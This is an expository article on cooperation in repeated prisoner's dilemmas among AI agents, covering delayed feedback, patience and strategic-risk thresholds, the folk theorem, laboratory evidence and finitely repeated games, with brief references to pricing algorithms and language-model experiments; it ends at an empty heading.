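# Cooperation among AI agents under repeated and delayed feedback

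## The dilemma, repetition and the kinds of delay

The theory of repeated games is the study of how players act when they face the same situation repeatedly and can react to what happened before. Economists developed it to explain how firms and people keep cooperating when no court makes them. Computer scientists also apply it to artificial agents, such as programs that set prices, bid for advertising space or steer robots for different owners. Such agents often face a social dilemma, in which each does better by taking advantage of the others, but all do worse if everyone does this than if they had cooperated. Whether they cooperate depends a good deal on what each agent learns about the others and when.

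### One round

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with no binding agreement. The table gives the payoff of the player who picks the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Every worked example below uses these standard payoffs. Their order matters more than the exact numbers, because any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Many authors also require 2R > T + S. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) explain in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that this condition prevents two players from doing better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns would give each player an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

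If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and the player doesn't need to predict the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so neither needs to know what the other wants. Two players who follow this argument get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

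A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches to defection raises its payoff from 3 to 5. If only one player defects, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single round. More capable players don't escape it, and the recent language models tested in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defected throughout the one-shot dilemmas.

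### What repetition adds

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form one hundred times. The equilibrium required the colleagues to defect unconditionally, but they did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of the report and distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games with no fixed end. He also noted that in the second kind, a player can sensibly cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, a strategy now called grim trigger.

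The stage game is the game played in each round, here the prisoner's dilemma. A history is the record of all moves so far. A strategy is a rule that assigns a move, or a probability for each move, to every possible history. Each round has four possible outcomes, so after ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories. A strategy covers all of them, including those that could never occur if the player followed it.

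Repetition matters because it lets players respond to each other's earlier moves, which they can't do in a single-round game. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who keeps defecting against it gets a payoff of 5 in the first round of defection and 1 in each round after that.

To compare 5 now with a loss later, a player needs an exchange rate between rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to the same payoff now. A stream of payoffs v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on is then worth

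v₀ + δv₁ + δ²v₂ + …

With δ = 0.9, unbroken mutual cooperation yields a total discounted payoff of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and unbroken mutual defection yields 10. Multiplying these totals by 1 − δ gives the per-round payoffs, 3 and 1.

The discount factor δ can also represent the probability that the game continues after each round, with no discounting of payoffs. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A continuation probability of 0.5 gives two rounds on average, and 0.9 gives ten. For a risk-neutral player, who cares only about the expected total payoff, the calculation is the same as for discounting. If a player discounts and also faces a random end, the two numbers multiply, so a discount factor of 0.95 and a continuation probability of 0.9 give an effective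 δ of 0.855.

Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, think that continuation probability suits machines better than a preference for earlier payoffs. Any machine can fail at any moment, but it is questionable whether a program should prefer today's payoff as people do. Experimenters also favour continuation probability because they can control it. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced random stopping into the laboratory in 1978, with continuation probabilities of 0.105, 0.5 and 0.895, which imply averages of about 1.1, 2 and 9.5 rounds.

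Nash equilibrium is too weak a test once players can make threats. Burkov and Chaib-draa show this with a different game, in which a player loses 2 a round by punishing a defector forever but only 1 by tolerating the defection. Two grim triggers still form a Nash equilibrium if the players are patient enough, because neither expects to have to carry out the threat. But after an actual defection the victim would rather tolerate it, so an opponent who can work this out has no reason to fear the threat.

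A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats. It is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing after any history of play, including histories that the strategies would never produce. With the standard payoffs, the threat in grim trigger is credible, because against a player who will defect forever, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Constant mutual defection is a subgame perfect equilibrium however patient the players are, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Cooperation is possible only if δ is above a minimum, called the patience threshold.

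### Five things that "delayed feedback" can mean

In the basic model, each player sees the other's last move before choosing again, can change its own move every round, and receives its payoff immediately. Feedback can be delayed in at least five ways.

A player may learn of the other's move late. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen watched two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon react to each other. According to Eisen's account in the AI Incident Database, one program set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the rival's, and several hours later the rival's program raised its own price to 1.270589 times the new price. Every cycle therefore raised both prices by about 27%. Brown and MacKay (2019) recall in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that the book, a work about flies, ended up at nearly $24 million. The booksellers weren't playing a prisoner's dilemma, but in each cycle one seller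 undercut the other for several hours without a response. In a dilemma, each extra round before discovery lets a defector collect 5 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

Results may also arrive in batches. For example, two advertising programs might each refrain from bidding on the other company's brand name as a search term, while the platform publishes the week's auction results every Sunday night. A defection on Monday then stays hidden for most of a week, while one on Sunday shows up almost immediately. If each day's figures are a noisy sign of what the other program did, a batch has an advantage over seven late daily reports, because a week of figures read together is better evidence than any one day's.

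Sometimes an agent sees everything in time but can't change its action quickly. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two changed prices within an hour, one daily, and two weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. In Brown and MacKay's model, slow firms know that a fast rival will respond to any price they set, so they have less to gain from a low one. Slowness on one side therefore raises prices in the model without any threat of punishment. High prices here count as cooperation between sellers, at their customers' expense.

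Payoffs may arrive late even when the moves are visible. *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and Wu, 2025) notes that in online advertising, a purchase can come hours or even weeks after the first contact with a customer. A delay may not matter to a player who knows the game, because if every payoff arrives d rounds late, the value of every strategy shrinks by the same factor δᵈ and their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if only some payoffs are late, for instance if the gain from defecting is immediate and the gain from cooperating isn't. Late payoffs also make it harder for an agent to learn from its rewards which action was good. If the payoff is the agent's only evidence of what the other player did, the agent also learns of that move late.

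Finally, the harm may build up in something the agents share. Suppose two marketing programs send their messages through the same mail server. Each extra mass mailing brings in a few sales today, but over weeks it lowers the server's reputation with spam filters, until the honest messages of both programs stop getting through. This problem would remain even if each program could see the other's mailings immediately, because today's mailings change the game both will play next month. A model of this needs a state, here the server's reputation, and a repeated game with such a state is called a stochastic game.

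These delays can affect cooperation differently, so they can't be treated as a single quantity. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes that all seem to speed a relationship up: a lower interest rate (which means more patient players), a shorter period during which players must stick to an action, and a shorter wait for accumulated reports. When players see each other's actions exactly, the three changes are equivalent. When players see only imperfect signs of those actions, a lower interest rate always widens the scope for cooperation, but once that rate is small, shortening the action period or the wait for reports always narrows it.

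Engineered systems also mix the kinds of delay. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two language-model agents play a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs through a server. When an agent changed its move, the change reached the server after a set delay, and the other agent was notified at the same moment. Payoffs depended on the moves recorded by the server. Although the title refers to communication delays, the setup delayed both the action and the news of it, so it involves slow action at least as much as late observation. Mutual cooperation fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20, a pattern one would not expect from a single scale running from fast to slow.

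### Three kinds of agent

Researchers have put three kinds of artificial player into these games. The first, a fixed program, follows a rule its author wrote in advance, as the booksellers' programs did. A game with no fixed end has infinitely many possible histories, and a program with finite memory cannot store a separate instruction for each, so the rule usually sorts them into a few internal states. Grim trigger needs two states, one for histories in which nobody has defected and one for all others.

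The study of such programs in repeated dilemmas goes back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited people to submit strategies for a computer tournament. Fourteen entries played each other in the first tournament and 63 in the second, with the standard payoffs, and Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won both. For the second, Axelrod announced a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move, which implies 289 rounds on average, but he drew five match lengths beforehand and used them for every pair. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to run again and replayed that tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays, and a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen won 31%. They also added newer strategies and concluded that the original field had been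 especially favourable to tit-for-tat.

A reinforcement learner starts without a real strategy and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Repetition gives the learner time to practise and gives the other player a chance to respond to its earlier moves, two roles that are easy to confuse. Burkov and Chaib-draa complained in 2013 that computer scientists had mostly used repetition for practice. Most of the learning algorithms they surveyed settled into behaviour that ignores the history of play, which in the prisoner's dilemma means constant defection. Late payoffs create a separate problem for a learner. If the reward for Monday's move arrives on Thursday, a simple learning rule credits it to Thursday's move.

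A language model reads a description of the game and a record of play, then writes its next move. Tewolde and colleagues observe that it needs no training on the particular game, whereas researchers have to build fixed programs and reinforcement learners for a specific set of rules. The model can also be told about a delay. Every second, Nishimoto and colleagues' agents received the last 15 seconds of play, were told how long updates would take, and produced a guess about the opponent's character, a forecast and a move.

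Researchers still use Axelrod-type strategies to describe how language models play. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) matches the models' moves to the strategies that fit them best. In one of its games without communication, two models cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. Each then copied the other's previous move, so that one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 both had given up on cooperation, and they defected in every round through round 30.

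## How repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium

### The patience threshold

Suppose both players use grim trigger and one of them considers defecting. If it cooperates, it gets 3 in this round and in every later one. If it defects, it gets 5 now, but the other player will never cooperate again, so the best it can get from then on is 1 a round. With general payoffs, steady cooperation is worth

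R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

and defection is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ turns this into R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives the patience threshold:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the standard payoffs, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.67. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 and defection 6.5. The two are equal at 0.5 because a defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round. If the game continues with probability 0.5 after each round, the defector can expect one more round, so the expected loss is also 2.

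Below this threshold, no other strategy can sustain mutual cooperation in every round. As Dal Bó and Fréchette note, grim trigger has the strongest possible punishment, since a player who keeps defecting always gets at least 1. Less cooperative arrangements may need less patience, though. Two players could take turns exploiting each other and threaten permanent defection if either refuses its turn as the victim. With the standard payoffs, the victim gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on if it goes along, and 1 in every round if it refuses, so it prefers to go along if δ is above 0.25.

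### One deviation at a time

The comparison above covers only a player who defects and then keeps defecting, not one who, for example, defects for three rounds, cooperates for two and then defects again. Nobody could check every such plan, but the one-shot deviation principle makes that unnecessary. If no player can gain, after any history, by departing from its strategy for one round and then returning to it, no more complicated departure can be profitable either.

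*Repeated Games*, a lecture summary from the London School of Economics, proves that if any plan beats a strategy, some single departure from that strategy is also profitable. Suppose a complicated plan beats the strategy by an amount x. Discounting makes distant rounds nearly worthless, so there is a date after which all remaining payoffs together are worth less than x/2. A player who follows the plan up to that date and the original strategy afterwards still gains at least x/2, so a plan with finitely many departures also beats the strategy. If the last departure in that plan isn't profitable by itself, the player can drop it and keep the gain. Repeating this step must eventually reach a single departure that is profitable.

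The one-shot deviation principle can fail without discounting. In the LSE counterexample, one person chooses a or b in every period, forever, and receives 1 for choosing a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b is a mistake because it yields 0, but changing any single choice still yields 0.

If nobody has defected under grim trigger, the test gives the threshold of 0.5. If someone has, defection is the best reply to an opponent who will defect forever. For grim trigger to be subgame perfect, a player must also react to its own defections. If it reacted only to the other player's, then after defecting once it would have to cooperate in the next round, because the other player had not yet defected. It would get 0 in that round, because the opponent would now be defecting. Defecting would give it a higher payoff, so this version isn't subgame perfect.

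Tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's last move, but the test has to cover all four outcomes of the last round. The table uses the standard payoffs to compare what a player gets by following tit-for-tat against another tit-for-tat player with what it gets by making the opposite move once.

| Last round | Following tit-for-tat | Departing once | Following is best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | δ ≥ 2/3 |
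| Only the other player defected | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| Only this player defected | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| Both defected | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | δ ≤ 1/4 |

The top two conditions hold together only at δ = 2/3 and the bottom two only at δ = 1/4, so with these payoffs tit-for-tat is never subgame perfect. Game Theory 101's online lecture *Tit-for-Tat Isn’t Subgame Perfect* allows an exception at a single value of the discount factor, but that exception exists only if the two values of δ are equal, which requires T + S = R + P. Tit-for-tat fails for patient players because it requires them to retaliate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, the other would have done better as an unconditional cooperator.

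Tit-for-tat is still a Nash equilibrium if δ is at least 2/3, because two players who start by cooperating never reach the other three cases. It requires a higher δ than grim trigger because a defector can restore cooperation by cooperating for one round while the other player retaliates. At δ = 0.6, defecting every other round against tit-for-tat earns about 7.8, slightly more than the 7.5 from steady cooperation.

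Win-stay lose-shift requires both players to defect after a round in which their moves differed. A player who cooperates instead gets 0 rather than 1 and prolongs the punishment, so it has no reason to deviate there. It may, however, have reason to defect when both players are cooperating. It then gets 5, followed by 1 in a round of mutual defection, then 3 again. This gains T − R now and loses R − P one round later, so the strategy is an equilibrium only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). With the standard payoffs, both differences are 2 and the threshold is 1, so win-stay lose-shift fails at every δ below 1. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe it as a subgame perfect equilibrium for sufficiently patient players, but that holds only if T − R is smaller than R − P. If T were 4 instead of 5, for example, the threshold would be 0.5.

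A longer punishment fixes this. If both players defect for two rounds after any defection and then return to cooperation, the threshold with the standard payoffs is about 0.62, and with three rounds it is about 0.54. Further rounds bring the threshold closer to grim trigger's 0.5, so players who are only slightly more patient than that minimum need long punishments to sustain cooperation.

### Recovering from a mistake

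Forgiveness is useful because players sometimes defect by accident. The next table shows how two players with the same strategy move after one of them accidentally defects. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the mistaken player's move is listed first.

| Both players use | Mistake | Next round | Round after that | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | D, C | D, D | D, D | Mutual defection |
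| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | Each defects in turn |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | Mutual cooperation |

After one mistaken defection, two grim-trigger players each earn 2 less in every later round than they would by cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players average 2.5 each per round until another mistake occurs. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their long-run average as (R + P + S + T)/4, or 2.25 with the standard payoffs. They would get the same average by choosing at random. Two win-stay lose-shift players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

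This is a large advantage in evolutionary simulations, where successful strategies spread. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reports simulations in which every strategy contained some randomness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 90% of the runs had reached steady cooperation after ten million generations, and strategies close to win-stay lose-shift dominated almost 92% of those. In *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?* (Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg, 2007), however, selection favoured win-stay lose-shift only if the benefit of cooperation was above a critical value, and permanent defection otherwise. Selection never favoured tit-for-tat, though its presence lowered the critical value.

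Win-stay lose-shift is also weak against permanent defectors, because it cooperates with them every other round. With the standard payoffs, the defector then alternates between 5 and 1. This averages 3, the same as steady cooperation, and the defector gets the 5 first.

### The folk theorem

Mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that patient players can sustain. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, so the result became known as the folk theorem. It covers all average payoffs that are feasible and individually rational.

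Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by mixing outcomes of the stage game in some proportion. The pair (4, 1.5) is feasible because it is the average of (3, 3), from mutual cooperation, and (5, 0), from one-sided defection. The pair (4, 4) is not feasible because no outcome gives the two players more than 6 in total.

A payoff is individually rational if it exceeds the player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player can do no worse than defect, and the best reply to defection yields 1, so each player's average payoff must exceed 1 to be individually rational. The pair (4, 1.5) meets this condition. The pair (4.5, 0.75) is feasible but fails it, because the second player could get more by always defecting.

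James Friedman published a version of the theorem in 1971. If each player gets more from some outcome than from a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, sufficiently patient players can sustain that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. To prove it, let the players take the agreed actions until someone departs and then play the stage-game equilibrium forever. Write v for a player's payoff from the agreed actions, d for the most it can get in one round by departing, and e for its payoff in the stage-game equilibrium. By the one-shot deviation principle, the arrangement holds if

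v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δe

for every player. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches e, which is less than v, so the condition must hold once δ is high enough. Grim trigger is the special case with v = 3, d = 5 and e = 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Friedman's version covers every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs, because the minimax payoff and the stage-game equilibrium payoff are both 1. In other games, players can push each other's payoffs below the stage-game equilibrium payoff, and this harsher threat can support more outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the general result for two players. For any feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs, a subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those averages whenever δ is close enough to 1. Hitting the averages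 exactly may require a random draw, seen by both players, that selects the outcome to play. Without one, they can come close by rotating among outcomes.

The hard part of the proof is that punishing can hurt the punisher, sometimes more than the player being punished. In earlier proofs, for players who don't discount, anyone who refused to punish faced longer and longer punishments. This doesn't work with discounting, because even an endless punishment then lowers a player's total payoff by only a limited amount. Fudenberg and Maskin instead have both players minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds after any departure and then return to the agreed actions. If either departs during the punishment, the count starts again. The punishment has to be long enough to cancel the gain from the original departure, but short enough that a player would rather complete it and return to the agreed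 actions than receive its minimax payoff forever. For patient players, some length satisfies both conditions. A player who resists the punishment gets at most its minimax payoff in that round and delays the return to the agreed actions.

With three or more players, the result needs another condition. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players each choose one of two options, and all receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they then get 0 as well. No subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are. The theorem holds if the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players, because the group can then reward those who carried out a punishment without rewarding the player they punished.

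Repetition can sustain cooperation but doesn't guarantee it, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium at every δ. Very unequal arrangements can also be equilibria. With patient enough players and the standard payoffs, one player can exploit the other in almost two rounds out of three and cooperate in the rest, because the victim still averages slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

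Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Tirole described one natural response, which is to assume that firms settle on an equilibrium where no firm can do better without another doing worse. Many applied economists have gone further and assumed that players cooperate as soon as they are patient enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. This assumes a lot about how much the players trust each other.

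### The strategic-risk threshold

A player who isn't sure what the other will do has to consider the cost of cooperating with a defector. The simplest way to model this is to let each player choose once, at the start, between grim trigger and always defecting. The infinitely repeated game then shrinks to a two-by-two table. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.6, the player who picks the row gets these discounted totals:

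| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| **Always defect** | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so the players now face a coordination problem. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a criterion for such games in 1988. A strategy is risk dominant if it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either one. Against such an opponent, grim trigger averages (7.5 + 1.5)/2 = 4.5 in the table, and so does always defecting. Because the averages are equal, 0.6 is the strategic-risk threshold δ* for these payoffs.

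For the general formula it helps to measure payoffs in units of R − P, with mutual defection as zero. Mutual cooperation is then worth 1 a round. The gain from defecting on a cooperator is g = (T − R)/(R − P), and the loss from cooperating with a defector is l = (P − S)/(R − P). Two grim-trigger players get 1/(1 − δ) each. Grim trigger against a defector gets −l, since it loses once and then defects as well. The defector gets 1 + g in that match and 0 against another defector. With equal chances of meeting either strategy, grim trigger is at least as good if

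1/(1 − δ) − l ≥ 1 + g,

and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ δ* = (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

The standard payoffs have g = 1 and l = 0.5, so δ* = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The patience threshold, g/(1 + g), is 0.5 for the same payoffs.

Only δ* depends on S, through l. The patience threshold comes from comparing two plans against an opponent who is certain to start by cooperating, and the player never receives S under either plan because they never cooperate with a defector. If the opponent might be a defector, a player who cooperates in the first round risks losing P − S. If S were −5 instead of 0, the patience threshold would stay at 0.5 but δ* would rise to 0.8.

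Grim trigger is worth using only if the other player is likely enough to use it too. With the standard payoffs, the required probability is 100% at δ = 0.5, 50% at 0.6, 20% at 0.75 and about 6% at 0.9. Cooperation is therefore much safer at δ = 0.9 than at 0.6, although it is an equilibrium at both.

This derivation keeps only two of infinitely many strategies and assumes even odds, choices that may look arbitrary. Using tit-for-tat instead of grim trigger gives the same four totals, and other methods lead to the same δ*. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives it from a set of axioms, and *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015) derives it from a measure of riskiness. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) shows that above δ* there is an equilibrium that survives small changes in payoffs and small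 errors in what players observe. In this equilibrium, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and randomize after anything else.

### Evidence from people

In the laboratory, δ* has predicted cooperation better than the patience threshold has. Blonski and colleagues' experiment included payoffs with g = 1 and l = 8, at a continuation probability of 0.75. The patience threshold for these payoffs is 0.5, the same as for the standard payoffs, so cooperation was an equilibrium. But δ* was 0.9, and people hardly cooperated.

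Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants, most of whom played several repeated games in a row against changing partners. The figures are the percentages of people who cooperated on the opening move, before either player could react to the other.

| | Below patience threshold | At or above it | Below δ* | At or above δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 34 | 51 | 36 | 54 |
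| Seventh game | 14 | 49 | 16 | 56 |
| Fifteenth game | 17 | 53 | 20 | 63 |

People cooperated more when δ was above the patience threshold than when it was below, and the same was true of δ*. Both differences grew as people gained experience. But when δ lay between the two thresholds, people cooperated about as little as in one-shot games, so most of the cooperation above the patience threshold came from games that were also above δ*.

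A continuation probability above δ* wasn't enough for high cooperation either. At 0.875, 86% of people opened the seventh game with cooperation when g and l were both 1/3, but only about a third did when g was 0.5 and l was 3.5. That probability is well above δ* for the first set of payoffs and slightly above it for the second. By the calculation above, cooperation is worthwhile with the first set if the chance of meeting a cooperator is at least 5%, but the second set requires 35%. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation is high only where it is very robust to doubts about the other player. People also seem to update those doubts from experience. They were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so.

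People mostly used simple strategies. In 15 of the 17 experimental conditions for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report estimates, always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for the majority of strategies. Win-stay lose-shift was never common, despite its success in simulations. Tit-for-tat was common even though it generally isn't subgame perfect, so people don't restrict themselves to strategies that would be optimal after every history.

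Some people also cooperate when the continuation probability is below δ*. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 1,847 people, using payoffs with a patience threshold of 0.375 and a δ* of about 0.58. When people played each other, cooperation rose as the continuation probability increased from 0.4 to 0.55 to 0.85, but a considerable share cooperated even at 0.4 and 0.55. Learning algorithms in the same study followed δ* far more closely. The researchers suggest that earlier experiments found less cooperation below δ* because nearly all the participants in those experiments were university students.

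Communication can also change the prediction. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derived a critical discount factor for players who can talk before choosing their strategies. It differs from both thresholds here, and Andres found it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory.

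## Games with a known last round

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat deter defection by making it lead to worse payoffs in later rounds, so they work only when there are later rounds. Some relationships have a known end, such as when two companies' bidding programs both run on contracts that expire on 31 December. Standard theory predicts that selfish players in such a game never cooperate, even if the end is years away.

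### Backward induction

Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. Nothing follows round 10, so it is the same as a single-round game, and both defect whatever happened before. In round 9, both can predict that they will earn 1 each in round 10 regardless of what they do now. If the other player cooperates in round 9, a player earns 3 + 1 over the last two rounds by cooperating and 5 + 1 by defecting. If the other defects, the totals are 0 + 1 and 1 + 1. Defecting is better in both cases. In round 8, the two remaining rounds add 2 to every payoff, which leaves the comparison unchanged. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the players defect ten times and earn 10 each instead of the 30 each they would earn by always cooperating. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

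Patience doesn't help, because the backward induction argument works even if players don't discount future payoffs at all. A longer game doesn't help either, since cooperation unravels over 10,000 rounds in the same way as over ten. A game with a continuation probability of 0.9 also lasts ten rounds on average, but it can sustain cooperation because no round is known to be the last.

Players still defect in every round of any Nash equilibrium, even one that relies on empty threats. If there were a last round in which someone might cooperate, that player could defect there instead and lose nothing later, because both players defect in all the remaining rounds anyway. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* for a game in which players take turns deciding whether to help a new partner. With a known last round, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is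 never to help, even if everyone sees every move.

Backward induction relies on strong assumptions about what players believe about each other. In round 10, a player needs only to know its own payoffs. In round 9, it must also be sure that the other will be rational in round 10. In round 8, it must be sure that the other will be sure of this, and so on for each earlier round. The usual assumption is common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a player sees the other cooperate in round 1, at least one of these assumptions must be false, but the player can't work out from the theory which one to give up.

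### A chance that the other player is committed

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a little doubt about the other player can restore cooperation. Suppose player A is selfish and can't tell whether player B is also selfish or is a program that can only play tit-for-tat.

A short example needs a large chance that B is the program, say 3/4. In a ten-round game, it is then an equilibrium for a selfish B to cooperate through round 8 and defect in rounds 9 and 10, and for A to cooperate through round 9 and defect in round 10. The table shows what A can earn in the last three rounds after seven rounds of mutual cooperation.

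| A's moves in rounds 8, 9 and 10 | If B is tit-for-tat | If B is selfish | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, D | 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 | 9.25 |
| D, C, D | 5 + 0 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 | 9 |
| C, D, D | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 8 |
| D, D, D | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 7 |

A does best by cooperating until the last round. A selfish B that cooperates in round 8 gets 3, then 5 by defecting in round 9 and 1 in round 10, a total of 9. If it defected in round 8, it would get 5, but A would realise that B isn't tit-for-tat and would defect in the last two rounds, so B's total would be 7. If B first defected in round 1, it would earn 14 over the whole game instead of 30. A selfish B therefore imitates tit-for-tat until shortly before the end.

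If the chance that B is the program is below 2/3, this equilibrium fails, because A would rather defect in round 8. A selfish B then has to randomize in the closing rounds. Each further round of cooperation makes it more likely that B is the program, which gives A a reason to continue. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and on the chance that B is the program, but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate most of the time even if that chance is tiny.

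A simpler comparison shows why the number of rounds matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that B plays tit-for-tat, and that a selfish B would defect in every round. If A cooperates until B defects, and defects in the last round regardless, it does worse than always defecting by 1 in total against a selfish B, but better by 2n − 2 over n rounds against tit-for-tat. This strategy therefore has a higher expected payoff than always defecting if the game lasts at least eleven rounds.

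The result depends on what kind of unusual player the players suspect they might face. If A suspected B of cooperating unconditionally, A would have no reason to hold back from defecting. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in their 1986 paper on the folk theorem that, with a suitable choice of the unlikely type, almost any feasible and individually rational payoffs can arise in a long game with a known end. The theory can therefore explain cooperation in such a game, but we can predict little from it without knowing what the players suspect about each other.

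### Programs that cannot count to the end

Abraham Neyman dropped a different assumption in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985). His players are programs with a limited number of internal states, and a program needs enough states to count the rounds if it is to defect only in the last one.

A program needs ten states to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. While the other player keeps cooperating, each state always leads to the same next state. If the program used a cooperating state twice, it would loop forever and never defect. The nine rounds of cooperation therefore need nine different states, and the defection needs a tenth.

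If a program with at most nine states defects at all, it must therefore do so by round 9. Against grim trigger, first defecting in round 9 yields 5 + 1 in the last two rounds, the same total as the 3 + 3 from cooperating, and defecting earlier yields less. Two grim triggers, which have two states each, are therefore an equilibrium among programs with up to nine states, and they cooperate in all ten rounds.

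Neyman also proved that cooperation is possible with much larger programs. In long games, the number of states can grow as a fixed power of the number of rounds, and some equilibrium still gives both players almost the payoff from full cooperation. But limiting the size of programs does not protect cooperation if something outside the program counts the rounds, such as a server that sends the round number with each result.

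### What people do

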